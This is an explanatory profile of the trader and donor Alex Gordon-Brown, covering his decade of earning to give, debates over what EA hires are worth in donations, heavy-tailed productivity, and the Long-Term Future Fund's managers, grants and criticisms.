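# Alex Gordon-Brown on earning to give, grantmaking and the case for longtermist donations

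## Who Alex Gordon-Brown is, and who ran the Long-Term Future Fund

Alex Gordon-Brown is a trader in London. In 2013 he took the pledge of Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members promise part of their income to charity. Over the next ten years, he and his wife gave away nearly half of what they earned. He writes on the Effective Altruism Forum under the initials AGB. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find what helps others most, and then fund it or do it. Its main causes are global poverty, farmed animal welfare and risks that could end or cripple civilisation. Much of its money also goes to community building, which means recruiting, advising and supporting people in the movement.

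Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. People usually contrast it with direct work, where the job itself is meant to do good, for example at a charity or a research group. Earning to give was among the first EA ideas to reach the mainstream press, and much of the coverage was hostile. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In practice, longtermist donors mostly fund work on the risks from advanced AI.

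EA Funds is a platform where donors pool money and appointed managers grant it out. It was running four funds when it announced its merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. One of the four, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks, chiefly from AI, and specialised in small and speculative projects. According to the count EA Funds published when the LTFF closed, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was therefore a little over $40,000. In August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the platform launched a Transformative AI Fund to take the LTFF's place.

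### A decade of trading and giving

Gordon-Brown first came across the idea of giving away a large share of one's income in 2010, when he saw Toby Ord, an Oxford academic, on the BBC's *Daily Politics*. Ord was giving away everything he earned above £18,000 a year and gently suggesting that other people give 10%. Gordon-Brown liked him but thought the idea would never catch on. Two years later he did an internship in finance, which raised his estimate of what he could earn from about £50,000 a year to about £200,000. When he graduated in 2013, he pledged to give 20% of his income, though he privately aimed to give considerably more.

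In 2017 he was the guest on *Alex Gordon-Brown on making millions for charity each year*, an early podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. By then he had spent three and a half years as a quantitative trader and had donated hundreds of thousands of pounds. Quantitative traders program computers to buy and sell by set rules, usually very fast. 80,000 Hours estimated that those with five to ten years' experience earn between $300,000 and $10 million a year, depending on performance. Gordon-Brown and the host also discussed whether the work does harm. Gordon-Brown thought it highly likely to be good for the world on balance, and the host leaned the same way with less confidence.

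In his *AMA* (2024), an "ask me anything" thread on the Forum, Gordon-Brown named the firm as Jane Street. He added that most of his work there went into improving the pricing of equity exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that an investor can buy or sell as easily as a single share. He has since moved to a hedge fund. Along the way, he burned out in 2018, and he describes that year as a major derailment with a very large effect on his income and on how much he could donate.

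The fullest figures come from a retrospective that he posted on the Forum in November 2023. Over the decade, he and his wife had donated £1.5 million, which he put at 46% of their combined gross income. They also paid about £700,000 in taxes, spent about £550,000 and saved about the same, including pensions. These amounts total £3.3 million, of which £1.5 million is a little over 45%. The small difference from his 46% is consistent with rounding, and he offered the figures as indicative only. The household's income put it in the top 1% in Britain, but its spending was closer to the 90th percentile, and most of the donations came out of that difference.

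Four recipients had each received close to £250,000:

- Giving What We Can
- 80,000 Hours
- the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets
- funds managed by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, most recently its Top Charities Fund

Together they account for two thirds of the total. He said in the *AMA* that about £150,000 more had gone to AIM, which helps people found new charities, along with its predecessors and the charities that came out of it. He gave to 80,000 Hours between 2014 and 2018, when it was small and growing fast, and most of his giving to Giving What We Can came in 2021, as that organisation was starting up again. He estimated that his 2014 gift to 80,000 Hours and his 2015 gift to Charity Science, a forerunner of AIM, each covered more than 15% of the recipient's budget that year.

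He estimated that roughly 50% of the decade's giving went to global poverty (about £750,000), 45% to community building (about £675,000) and 5% to everything else (about £75,000). He did not list AI safety separately, so it can have received at most part of that last £75,000 over ten years. For comparison, the grants in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) include a single payment of $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. Some of the community-building money may have done more for AI safety indirectly, since 80,000 Hours helps people into careers in the field and now promotes a set of podcast episodes on transformative AI, but his figures don't show how much. Even on a generous reading, he comments on longtermist giving as someone who has donated mostly to global health and the movement's own institutions.

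He has written few posts on the Forum but many comments, and many of his arguments are in replies to other people. An older snapshot of his profile shows two posts and 259 comments. When he answered questions in December 2024, the retrospective was the second most upvoted post in the Forum's history. He also said then that he had been less involved in the community over the previous few years.

### The fund's managers, 2018 to 2021

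Gordon-Brown criticises the EA practice of giving promising individuals one-off grants, and the LTFF is the best-documented example of that practice. According to the published record, he never managed the fund. The "Alex" named on several of its 2019 write-ups is Alex Zhu.

Who the managers were matters more here than it would at a large foundation. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's departing lead explained that the new team would not inherit the old name because the LTFF's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". Crediting or blaming Gordon-Brown for a grant would therefore attribute other people's judgement to him.

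In autumn 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism appointed a team to manage the LTFF, hoping it would spend more time assessing each grant, have a wider network of personal contacts and publish fuller reasons for its decisions. The chair was Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who also worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019), which the Centre for Effective Altruism published the following July, announced that Fallshaw was stepping down and Wage would replace him as chair. It also announced new members for other EA Funds teams, but none for the LTFF.

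Zhu left early in 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) reported his departure that September, along with the arrival of Adam Gleave, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts. When the fund invited questions from the public in December 2020, it listed Wage, Toner, Habryka, Gleave and Bergal as its five managers. The announced departures of Fallshaw and Zhu and the arrivals of Gleave and Bergal account for every difference between this list and the 2018 one, so it is very unlikely that there was another manager whom nobody mentioned.

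Jonas Vollmer, who headed EA Funds, and his colleague Sam Deere described the next, more formal round of appointments in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (2021). Across three of the platform's funds, 66 new candidates applied through a private process. EA Funds judged them on work tests, relevant experience and references, and gave the successful ones two-year terms. At the LTFF, Bergal became chair, Habryka and Gleave stayed on, and Wage moved to an advisory role. Three guest managers joined for the spring round.

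| Date | Managers | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | Matt Fallshaw (chair), Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu | Nick Beckstead, Jonas Vollmer |
| July 2019 | Matt Wage (chair), Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Alex Zhu | no change announced |
| December 2020 | Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave, Asya Bergal | Nick Beckstead, Nicole Ross; occasionally Jonas Vollmer |
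| March 2021 | Asya Bergal (chair), Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave; guests Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen, Evan Hubinger | Nick Beckstead, Nicole Ross, Matt Wage |

Gordon-Brown is not listed in the table as a manager, guest or adviser. Gleave, who is listed, was a former quantitative trader who had been donating to effective charities since 2014, a description that would also fit Gordon-Brown fairly well.

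### The signatures on the grants

The fund's payout reports, which list grants with the managers' reasons, support the same conclusion. *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018) credits the new team's first round of grants to all five managers. From 2019 the managers signed individual write-ups, and the person keenest on a grant usually wrote the case for it. Toner, Wage, Zhu and Habryka signed write-ups in the April 2019 report. Fallshaw, who was still chair when the fund paid out that round in March, signed none. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence by itself that someone was not a manager, so the conclusion rests mainly on the team lists.

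Zhu had a small part in the 2019 reports. He wrote up three grants in April and, in EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), four more, for a combined $173,000. Personal details in his write-ups distinguish him from Gordon-Brown, who went from university into trading and was living and working in London throughout. In April, Zhu mentioned that one grantee had been chief technology officer of an enterprise software company they had founded together. In August, he disclosed that another had been a friend since their undergraduate years at MIT. A careless search could still confuse people with similar names, because four grant recipients in those two reports are also called Alex or Alexander: Lintz, Turner, Siegenfeld and Gietelink Oldenziel.

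All the write-ups in the next report, from November 2019, appear under the name of Habryka (2019), so none is attributed to an Alex. Habryka said on the Forum that he had written every one, though some reflected the team's consensus more than usual, and he promised longer explanations within a few weeks. In the April 2020 report from the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), a manager writing in the first person apologises for not having produced longer write-ups for the previous round, which suggests that this was Habryka again. For the rest of 2020 the roster is better evidence, and it does not list Gordon-Brown. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) again listed the regular team as Bergal, Gleave and Habryka.

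His wife, Denise Melchin, did join an EA Funds team in 2018, but it was the team for the separate EA Meta Fund, which supported community-building organisations and research into which causes to prioritise. A different Alex, Alex Foster, was also on that team. He was one of the five grant authors of *November 2018* (Ding, Foster and colleagues, 2018), which reported the Meta Fund's first round under its new managers.

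In March 2021 Vollmer and Deere said that EA Funds would name guest managers in payout reports rather than keep a continually updated public list, so the team lists alone cannot rule out that Gordon-Brown was briefly a guest manager after that spring. Nothing suggests that he was. He mentions no grantmaking post in his own accounts of his career in 2023 and 2024, and in a comment on funding risky new charities he describes his view as one "from the donor side".

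His formal role was on the board of a different organisation, Rethink Charity, a nonprofit in the EA community. It announced him as one of five new directors in an undated notice. The notice's short biography describes him as a longstanding member of the community who had spent most of his time since 2013 earning to give, and who had donated to movement-building organisations and to charities that GiveWell recommends. Another of the five, Ozzie Gooen, became a guest manager of the LTFF in 2021.

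## Earning to give or direct work: what a hire is worth in donations

For much of the decade in which Gordon-Brown was donating, the leaders of EA organisations told people like him that their labour was worth far more than their money. Anyone choosing between the two needs to estimate how much they would have to donate each year to do as much good as they would by working at one of those organisations. Gordon-Brown has argued since at least 2018 that the usual estimates are too high.

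### The price of talent

In December 2024 a Forum reader asked Gordon-Brown to put a yearly dollar figure on the gap between the person an organisation hires and the best candidate it turns down. The reader quoted two guesses. Abraham Rowe, who had run operations at the research group Rethink Priorities, put the gap below $10,000 for many junior roles and perhaps above $50,000 for more senior ones. Joey Savoie, a co-founder of AIM, thought one additional charity founder was worth about $1 million a year in donations to charities like AIM's. He would halve that for animal welfare, double it for global health and perhaps quadruple it for EA's own institutions.

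Gordon-Brown replied that a hire is worth, in donations, the lower of what the talent is worth and what it would cost to get the same talent another way. He gave the example of clean water, which is worth thousands of dollars a year to him. He would still refuse to pay $1,000 for a year's supply, because he can get it for far less. Asking an organisation how much it would miss somebody gives the value of their work, which is too high a figure whenever an equally good alternative would cost less.

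By this rule, Rowe and Savoie answered different questions. Rowe compared two people who had both applied, so the runner-up was already available as a cheap alternative. Savoie estimated what a founder achieves, and his $1 million figure holds only if there is no cheaper way to find another founder.

C depends mostly on how many more good people would apply if the job paid better. Gordon-Brown thinks employers often underestimate this because they never see the people put off by the salary. Those people rarely speak up, since admitting to passing up more impactful work over pay is very low-status in EA.

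He therefore counts an organisation as funding-constrained if it would raise salaries but lacks the money. Donations can then buy talent, and he thinks the value of a hire "struggles to make it out of low six figures", except in jobs that need a very specific mix of skills and experience, such as senior leadership at central EA organisations. Other employers have the money but can't pay more without drawing disapproval. For them C is practically infinite, so the value of a hire goes back up to V, which can be very high. He suggested that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in the movement, might be one of these employers. A charity that spends its money on bednets rather than staff needs a different test.

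He gave no data for the low six figures, and C could be higher because an employer that raises its offer to attract one candidate often has to raise its other salaries too. With 20 staff and a rise of $20,000 each, one better hire costs an extra $400,000 a year, although the higher pay would also help to keep the other 19 and fill later vacancies.

The salary he would accept himself fits his estimate. He said he would do direct work for about £45,000 a year if everything else about the job were ideal, and for 125% to 250% of that in practice, or roughly £56,000 to £113,000. He warned that this was not much of a guide to anyone else. He and his wife gave an average of £150,000 a year over their first decade. If those donations had stopped, hiring him would have cost the movement about £200,000 to £265,000 a year in salary and lost donations.

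### What organisations said about their recent hires

The high figures came mainly from surveys by 80,000 Hours. In March 2017, its *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* concluded that a typical recruit should earn to give if they could donate more than $500,000 over the few years the job would last. A correction soon followed, because the question had not made clear whether it meant a single sum or a yearly one. The corrected average was between $126,000 and $505,000, and the median between $77,000 and $307,000.

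The next survey, 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), fixed the period at three years. In 2018, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), it asked leaders how much compensation they would need today to be indifferent to a typical recent hire stopping work, for them or anyone else, for the next three years. In its report of the answers, *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), leaders rated their organisations 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint. 37 people responded, not all of them to every question, and 80,000 Hours warned that many answers were gut reactions.

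A later poll, the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, asked leaders separately about the gap between their first and second choices.

| Survey | What leaders valued | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Keeping a recent hire for three years | Median $250,000; about a third said over $500,000 | Some said over $10 million |
| 2018 | Keeping a recent hire for three years | Several hundred thousand dollars | Over $1 million |
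| 2024 | Making a hire instead of leaving the post empty | Average $272,222 | Average $1,450,000 |
| 2024 | Getting the first choice instead of the second | Average $88,737 | Average $455,278 |

The 2017 median for junior staff comes to about $83,000 a year, well within Gordon-Brown's range. The disagreement is over senior staff, where $10 million over three years is more than $3 million a year.

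Readers of the 2018 survey wondered why organisations that valued their staff so highly were turning away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), answered that leaders had been valuing people they had already found, trained and come to trust. A future hire is worth less, because all of that still has to happen and may fail. Small organisations can also absorb only a few newcomers at a time. An organisation that doesn't know what to do with more money will name a large sum for almost anyone. Even so, 80,000 Hours thought the figures were most relevant to someone deciding whether to accept a job offer or earn to give.

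One critic in the comments disagreed. Those who replied call him only "Alex", but he is very probably Gordon-Brown, since he had recruited for an employer outside EA and reasons much as Gordon-Brown does elsewhere. He argued that when an employer makes an offer, it has paid only for assessing the candidate. It still has to train them, slowly build trust and risk a bad match, all of which it avoids if the candidate stays in their current job and donates. Robert Wiblin, who had hosted Gordon-Brown's podcast episode and written the survey question, replied that employers have usually borne about half the costs by then. He added that hiring costs also count against donating if the donations pay for new hires. The critic doubted that they would, because organisations that couldn't grow any faster would spend extra money on higher salaries or pass it on as grants.

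Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, then offered a simple model in which an organisation spends $1 million a year, produces $10 million of value, and gains another $1 million of value from one more hire. The critic replied that this left out what senior staff would otherwise do with their time. If those staff could produce $950,000 of value by improving the organisation in other ways, the hire adds only $50,000, and the applicant has given up income they could have donated.

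Todd later agreed that candidates should use a lower figure than the survey's, but not much lower. He guessed that hiring takes a month of a senior employee's time, worth about five months of a junior's, which would reduce a junior hire's value over three years by 14%. That would cut $250,000 to about $215,000. He assumed that leaders had already subtracted the time they spend managing people, which the critic doubted. The survey had no question about this, and 80,000 Hours planned to replace the survey with in-depth interviews the following year.

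Later that month, in the comments on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of EA org leaders* (2018), Gordon-Brown also questioned the assumption that a runner-up for a job will find equally valuable work elsewhere. Suppose candidate A would generate $500,000 a year for an organisation after all costs, and runner-up B would generate $400,000. The organisation should give up no more than $100,000 a year to have A apply. But if B then finds equally valuable work elsewhere, the world gains nearly the full $500,000 from A's application. Gordon-Brown said that the main EA organisations typically made this assumption and that he used to find it credible. By October 2018 he thought B would more likely than not be out of work for a long time, or keep an ordinary job and donate much less than the sums under discussion.

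With his numbers, the value of A's application depends heavily on what B does instead. Let q be the chance that B finds equally valuable work that nobody else would have done, and ignore anything B donates otherwise. A's application is then worth $100,000 + q × $400,000 a year. At even odds that is $300,000, so somebody who could donate $150,000 should still take the job, and donating is better only if q is below one in eight. His doubts about B are therefore not enough on their own to favour donating. They become much stronger if other good applicants would have taken B's next job too, because B then only displaces someone else. Gordon-Brown believed, partly from private information, that the pool of rejected junior applicants was large and of high quality. If so, a new applicant adds only the difference between his or her work and that of the last person hired.

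Peter Hurford, who was hiring for Rethink Priorities, said in the same thread that it had been overwhelmed by excellent applicants and that he had turned away many he would have loved to hire. Rethink Priorities was then part of Rethink Charity, whose board Gordon-Brown joined at some point, so his and Hurford's accounts may not have been independent. A commenter from the charity The Life You Can Save also said that money was its main constraint. Todd thought potential hires differed greatly and suggested that Hurford should be pickier.

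The 2024 figures fall between the two positions. Leaders put the difference in value between their first choice and the runner-up at about a third of the value of filling the post. Even spread over three years, those differences are larger than Rowe's guesses. But in the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, the organisations also said they could productively use another $86 million between them in the coming year, with a median of $5 million each, which suggests they still have a use for donors.

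### The dispute over heavy tails

Paying a great deal for the best candidate makes more sense if a few people achieve most of what gets done. Max Daniel and Ben Todd reviewed the evidence in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021). In completed work in fields such as science, start-ups and publishing, they found that the top 1% accounted for from 4% to over 80% of the total. For simpler jobs such as cook or mail carrier, the share was 3% to 3.7%. Their best guess was that large differences predictable in advance are widespread in complex work whose results can scale up, but they called this debatable.

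Gordon-Brown, commenting as AGB, largely agreed with their practical advice but disliked the term "heavy-tailed". In mathematics, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding some value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows without limit. In everyday use, people mean that the top few hold a large share of the total. A distribution can easily be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense without the top few holding a large share.

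His main example was the log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense and tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. Suppose the logarithm of output is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Average output is then exp(σ²/2). The top 1% of people each produce at least exp(2.326σ), because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean. Their combined output, divided by the size of the whole population, is exp(σ²/2) × Φ(σ − 2.326), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dividing this by average output gives their share of the total, Φ(σ − 2.326).

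| Variance (σ²) | Output one standard deviation above the median, as a multiple of the median | Top 1% share, by formula | Top 1% share, in Gordon-Brown's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 1.3% | 1.28% |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 2.2% | 2.22% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 9.2% | 9.5% |

If everyone were equally productive, the top 1% would produce 1% of the total output. At a variance of 0.1, losing all of them would reduce the total by a little over 2%. They would be excellent hires, each producing about 2.2 times the average, but a movement that ignored everybody else would forgo almost 98% of the output. For the top 1% to produce 80% of the total, σ has to be about 3.2, and somebody one standard deviation above the median then produces about 24 times as much as the median.

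A thin-tailed distribution can even be more concentrated than a log-normal one with a low variance, such as 0.01 or 0.1. Gordon-Brown noted that in the positive half of a normal distribution, the top 1% hold about 3.5% of the total. He also considered Todd's remark that multiplying two normally distributed factors, such as intelligence and effort, can produce heavy-tailed outcomes. With two factors distributed roughly like IQ scores, the top 1% accounted for just 1.6% of the total.

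His point also affects careers advice. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) suggested that in fields with heavy-tailed and partly predictable performance, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. In a log-normal field, the move to the 95th percentile multiplies output by 2.2 if log output has a variance of 1, but by only 1.3 if the variance is 0.1. A threefold gain needs log output to have a standard deviation of about 1.4, in which case the top 1% produce roughly 17% of the total. Some fields probably have a spread that wide, but knowing that a field's output is log-normal isn't enough to identify them.

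Daniel accepted the mathematics. He replied that he and Todd had meant to direct readers to the top 1% share and away from a yes-or-no label, and conceded that the summary had not made this clear. But he defended the term by comparing it to "exponential growth", which people find useful even though an exponential curve can look straight over the range that matters. Gordon-Brown answered that he would object to that phrase too if he kept seeing it lead people to bad conclusions, as "heavy-tailed" did in EA. He was happy to replace "is this heavy-tailed?" with "how heavy-tailed is it?"

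Another commenter objected that even a large top share may not reflect large differences in skill. The top 1% of successful authors stay on the *New York Times* bestseller list more than 25 times as long as the median author in that group, but small differences in skill may produce this gap in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Daniel and Todd agreed that talent alone need not explain such gaps. An employer paying for talent would want to know how much of the gap would persist when the person changed jobs.

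### Bankers who donate

Gordon-Brown's case for earning to give also rests on his own career. In his 2023 retrospective he wrote that critics imagine donors who long for meaningful work but have reluctantly concluded that money matters more. He doubts that even 20% of people who earn to give fit this description, and strongly suspects that those who do should stop. He likes trading, which resembles the games he plays in his spare time. Before he found EA, he thought he had to choose between being useful but miserable and being happy but worthless. He was relieved to learn that the money he was unusually good at earning had value too.

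He also thinks critics are wrong to compare a banker who donates with a doctor. Science and engineering graduates from elite universities often go into finance anyway, so the alternative is more often a banker who doesn't donate. Before EA, he planned to retire by 30 and perhaps do some volunteering. This argument is a good answer to people who think he should have done something nobler, but it is less help to a graduate who would seriously consider direct work and still has to work out what a hire is worth.

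The columnist David Brooks made a different objection in the early days of earning to give. He argued that people grow more like those they spend their days with, so a trader who starts out caring about malaria will end up "more hedge fund, less malaria". Gordon-Brown accepts the psychology but says that people can choose their company outside work. He chose the EA community, and doubts that he would have given nearly as much without it. He was still giving after ten years, which counts against Brooks, but he is only one case. Donors who lost interest are unlikely to write retrospectives, and Gordon-Brown warns readers about selection effects in whose career stories they hear. The risk that his own values will drift still affects when he gives.

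Others object that the trading itself does harm. In his 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, Gordon-Brown defended market-making, in which a firm stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade when they want to. He compared a market-maker to a shop, except that it moves goods across time rather than space. But he granted that market-making might be less useful than it used to be, and that one more trader might add little in markets that were already fast and liquid. If so, almost all the good an extra trader does comes from the donations. In 2024 he felt happier about this work than he had in 2017, partly because of the exchange-traded funds he had helped to price. He thought it was much too soon to judge his newer work at the hedge fund, and that there was some chance he would come to regret it.

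The message that talent was scarce and money plentiful had bad effects on him. He saved more, partly because he would not have felt comfortable taking a pay cut of well over 50% for direct work without a large cash reserve. In 2018 he upended his career for reasons to do with EA, and he burned out the same year. He doesn't blame the messaging for the burnout. He describes four separate difficulties, each of which he could probably have handled alone, and compares taking on more in that state to risking a second concussion soon after the first. But he thinks incentives in the community push people towards burnout at above-average rates. The community had earlier protected him from the drift Brooks described, but by about 2021 the sense that other EAs thought his money worthless had tempted him to keep it, and he thinks that to some extent he did.

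In 2018, 80,000 Hours advised most people who might suit one of its priority careers to try that first, with a back-up plan. It described earning to give as a good option for many of the rest. Hurford suggested in the same discussion that it might be the best option for more than half of the people committed enough to fill in the EA Survey. Gordon-Brown noticed a distinct change of tone in 2023, when organisations found they could not raise the money they needed.

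A year later a reader asked him whether the typical member of the movement should try earning to give early on, or at least take an ordinary job and donate significantly. He leaned strongly towards yes for the typical survey respondent. He guessed about 35% of students and early-career people at EA Global, a conference that selects for people who can contribute directly, should do so. He had no clear view about Forum readers, who fall somewhere in between. He said his wife's attempt to find an "impactful" job straight after university had influenced him, and that he had seen many others in similar positions, most of whom left the movement without writing about it.

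## One-off grants, institutions and the checking of grantmakers

People who want to do direct work but can't find a job at an EA organisation can apply for a one-off grant, a single payment that supports one person or a very small group for a limited time while they study, do research or start a project. In December 2024 a reader asked Gordon-Brown why he gave mostly to established institutions rather than, for instance, letting someone else make riskier bets for him. He answered that the system of one-off grants to promising individuals was "pretty dysfunctional" and that he was reluctant to put much money into it.

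He objected that funders have to spend a lot of time on evaluation and that the system causes grantees a lot of pain. Most people would rather be employees than contractors, and he thinks even contractors have far better job security than people who live on these grants. He also doubted that the work was good enough to make up for these drawbacks. As he understands it, large private companies are generally more productive than small ones because they spread their overheads more widely and let employees specialise. He thinks these gains continue until a company is far larger than any EA organisation.

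He gave no figures for any of this. The point about company size is the weakest, because productive companies tend to grow, so size may be partly a result of productivity. The other two problems are hard to solve together, because a funder that paid for three years at a time would offer more security but would have more to lose from a bad choice and more reason to investigate each applicant.

Gordon-Brown allowed for exceptions when he knows a project much better than other funders do, and for AIM, which he thinks reduces these problems about as well as anyone can. He contrasted his own giving with that of the EA Infrastructure Fund, another pool on the EA Funds platform. He did not mention the LTFF, but its payout reports are still a good test of his argument.

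### How the fund chose its grants

For the round it paid out in March 2019, the LTFF took applications for about a month. It then received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two more weeks. The managers voted and suggested amounts in a shared spreadsheet, discussed the applications and agreed on 23 recommendations worth $923,150. Any manager could veto a grant. The Centre for Effective Altruism then checked that each grant was feasible and fitted its charitable objectives. It rejected one, which was funded privately instead, and was still considering another when a private donor paid for it. This left the fund with 21 grants.

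| Report | Total | Grants | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $875,150 | 21 | $41,700 | $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality |
| August 2019 | $415,697 | 13 | $32,000 | $75,080 to Jess Whittlestone, for AI policy research |
| April 2020 | $552,900 (stated as $488,350) | 12 | $46,100 | $100,000 each to 80,000 Hours and MIRI |

The 2019 totals match the grants that EA Funds listed, but for the last round, the total stated in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) is $64,550 lower than the sum of the grants on the same page. Nearly half of the listed money went to 80,000 Hours, MIRI and Rethink Priorities, so the fund did not support only individuals.

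Donors mostly read the case for a grant from its strongest supporter, though Habryka often included his doubts. He recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student who was supporting himself by teaching and wanted more time for AI safety. Turner was trying to define "impact" mathematically, so that an AI system told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and leave the rest of the world alone. Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. But he admired how Turner had taught himself the field, and researchers he trusted were more excited about the work than he was. Without their endorsement, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none.

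Zhu's case for giving $30,000 to Nikhil Kunapuli was much shorter. Kunapuli was studying how organisms and ecosystems cope with change, to clarify ideas about safe AI. Zhu found his research directions promising and said he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Zhu gave nearly the same reasons for two other $30,000 grants in that round. In all three cases, researchers at MIRI were to assess the quality of the work.

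Adam Gleave gave more evidence for a $55,000 grant to Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley. The money would pay contractors to write and check questions for a benchmark of how well language models could predict human moral judgements. Most such benchmarks have few users, but some become extremely influential, and Hendrycks had already created several. Gleave worried most that a model could predict these judgements without being any safer, and that other researchers might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

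Institutions could also be hard to judge. Helen Toner, who wrote the case for $100,000 to MIRI in 2020, called it challenging to evaluate. It kept much of its research private, and much of its public work fitted no existing discipline. She relied on the team's record, some recent hires and the fact that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted one of MIRI's papers on decision theory. In 2019 Matt Wage recommended $50,000 for Ought, a nonprofit trying to use ideas from AI safety research in real applications. Ought needed good hires more than money, but the fund wanted to help it depend less on its two main funders.

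These write-ups support Gordon-Brown's complaint about evaluation. Habryka was least confident about a $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study machine learning and AI safety. He had received generally positive reviews of Lummis's work but had not had time to look into them, and he accepted less checking because the grant was small. That was reasonable, because 20 hours of checking by a manager whose time is worth $100 an hour would add 20% to the cost of a $10,000 grant but only 0.2% to the cost of a $1 million grant.

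Private donors face the same problem. Gordon-Brown spends about 25 hours a year evaluating individual opportunities. At the LTFF's average grant size, his household's £150,000 a year would pay for four or five grants, so he would have five or six hours for each.

The evidence on insecurity is more mixed. Habryka recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, a researcher who had recently left AI Impacts. He argued that organisations in the field had long paid too little for their staff to save much, so people whose jobs didn't work out had to look for quick income instead of the right role. Here a one-off grant temporarily relieved insecurity that employment had caused. Habryka said he would want to study her research much more closely if she asked for more money in six months.

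Some grants even helped people to specialise. Turner's gave him time away from teaching, and Gleave recommended $10,000 for Vincent Luczkow, a master's student in Montreal, partly for the same purpose. Sören Mindermann received $36,982 to supplement a £15,000 stipend at Oxford, because Habryka believed that the university's budget rules kept Mindermann's institute from paying him more. All three were already at universities, and the fund paid for something those universities would not or could not provide. Gordon-Brown's argument about size applies much better to people who work alone.

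### Complaints about the managers

The first complaints were about how little the LTFF did. In July 2018 a Forum user pointed out that it had made only one grant, of about $14,000, since its launch in February 2017 and held more than $1 million. Nick Beckstead, then its only manager, also worked at Open Philanthropy, which could fund most of the grants he wanted to make. He had said in April that he lacked the time to vet unsolicited proposals from small new projects. He worried less about wasting money on them than about failed projects staying around and keeping better ones from replacing them.

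Within weeks, Beckstead paid out everything in the LTFF and in the community fund he also ran. The money went to MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give. An anonymous critic complained that he had justified more than $1 million in one paragraph and four bullet points. Others said donors could have guessed these recipients themselves, and one monthly donor decided to cancel.

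Gordon-Brown's preference for institutions would not have satisfied these critics. Donors who want to support well-known organisations can do so directly, as he does, without having to trust a fund manager. A pooled fund is more useful to them if it finds projects they would not have found themselves, and these tend to be small and hard to evaluate.

The team that took over that autumn published much more, which gave readers more to question. In August 2019 Zhu disclosed personal ties to three of the four recipients he wrote up. One had been living with him for about six weeks and helping with odd jobs. Another was a software company whose chief executive was a friend and former housemate. The third was a friend from MIT. These three and the former business partner he had recommended in April received $83,000 of the $173,000 he wrote up that year.

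Habryka told a reader who asked about conflicts of interest that managers noted possible conflicts in the spreadsheet, their own or a colleague's, and the others then decided whether the manager concerned should withdraw from voting. If that manager's vote had still affected the result, the fund disclosed the connection and sometimes added a second opinion, as Habryka did for the man living with Zhu. The fund did not yet have a precise definition of a conflict, although the Centre for Effective Altruism was drafting a stricter policy. So far, the group had always agreed with the manager's own view on whether to withdraw. The managers may have been scrupulous, but the same would happen if colleagues were reluctant to overrule each other.

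Another reader had noticed that few of the independent AI safety researchers in the 2019 rounds had any visible record of online work. Habryka said few people with such a record had applied, and that Zhu had found some of the grantees by networking. Managers who are short of time have good reason to rely on personal acquaintance, because it makes evaluation easier, but it also produces conflicts of interest.

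Public scrutiny has costs too. In the discussion of the April grants under *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), one commenter called EA "vetting constrained", meaning it lacked people who could assess projects. The commenter feared that some of the criticism would discourage people from becoming grantmakers, and even more from publishing their reasons or answering questions about them. A potential applicant replied that people who direct so much of the movement's money need to hear all the criticism they can get.

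Habryka's own enthusiasm declined. In EA Funds' August 2019 report, he estimated very roughly that the round was 25% less cost-effective than the one before. He explained that he could mostly choose only among the people who applied, and often backed a project because it was one of the few of its kind. In November, he reported that the managers had run out of time for detailed write-ups. By April 2020, he was putting less time into the fund because he was less excited about the value it could add at the margin. He hoped to explain why later, but gave himself only about a 40% chance of writing longer explanations for that round or the next.

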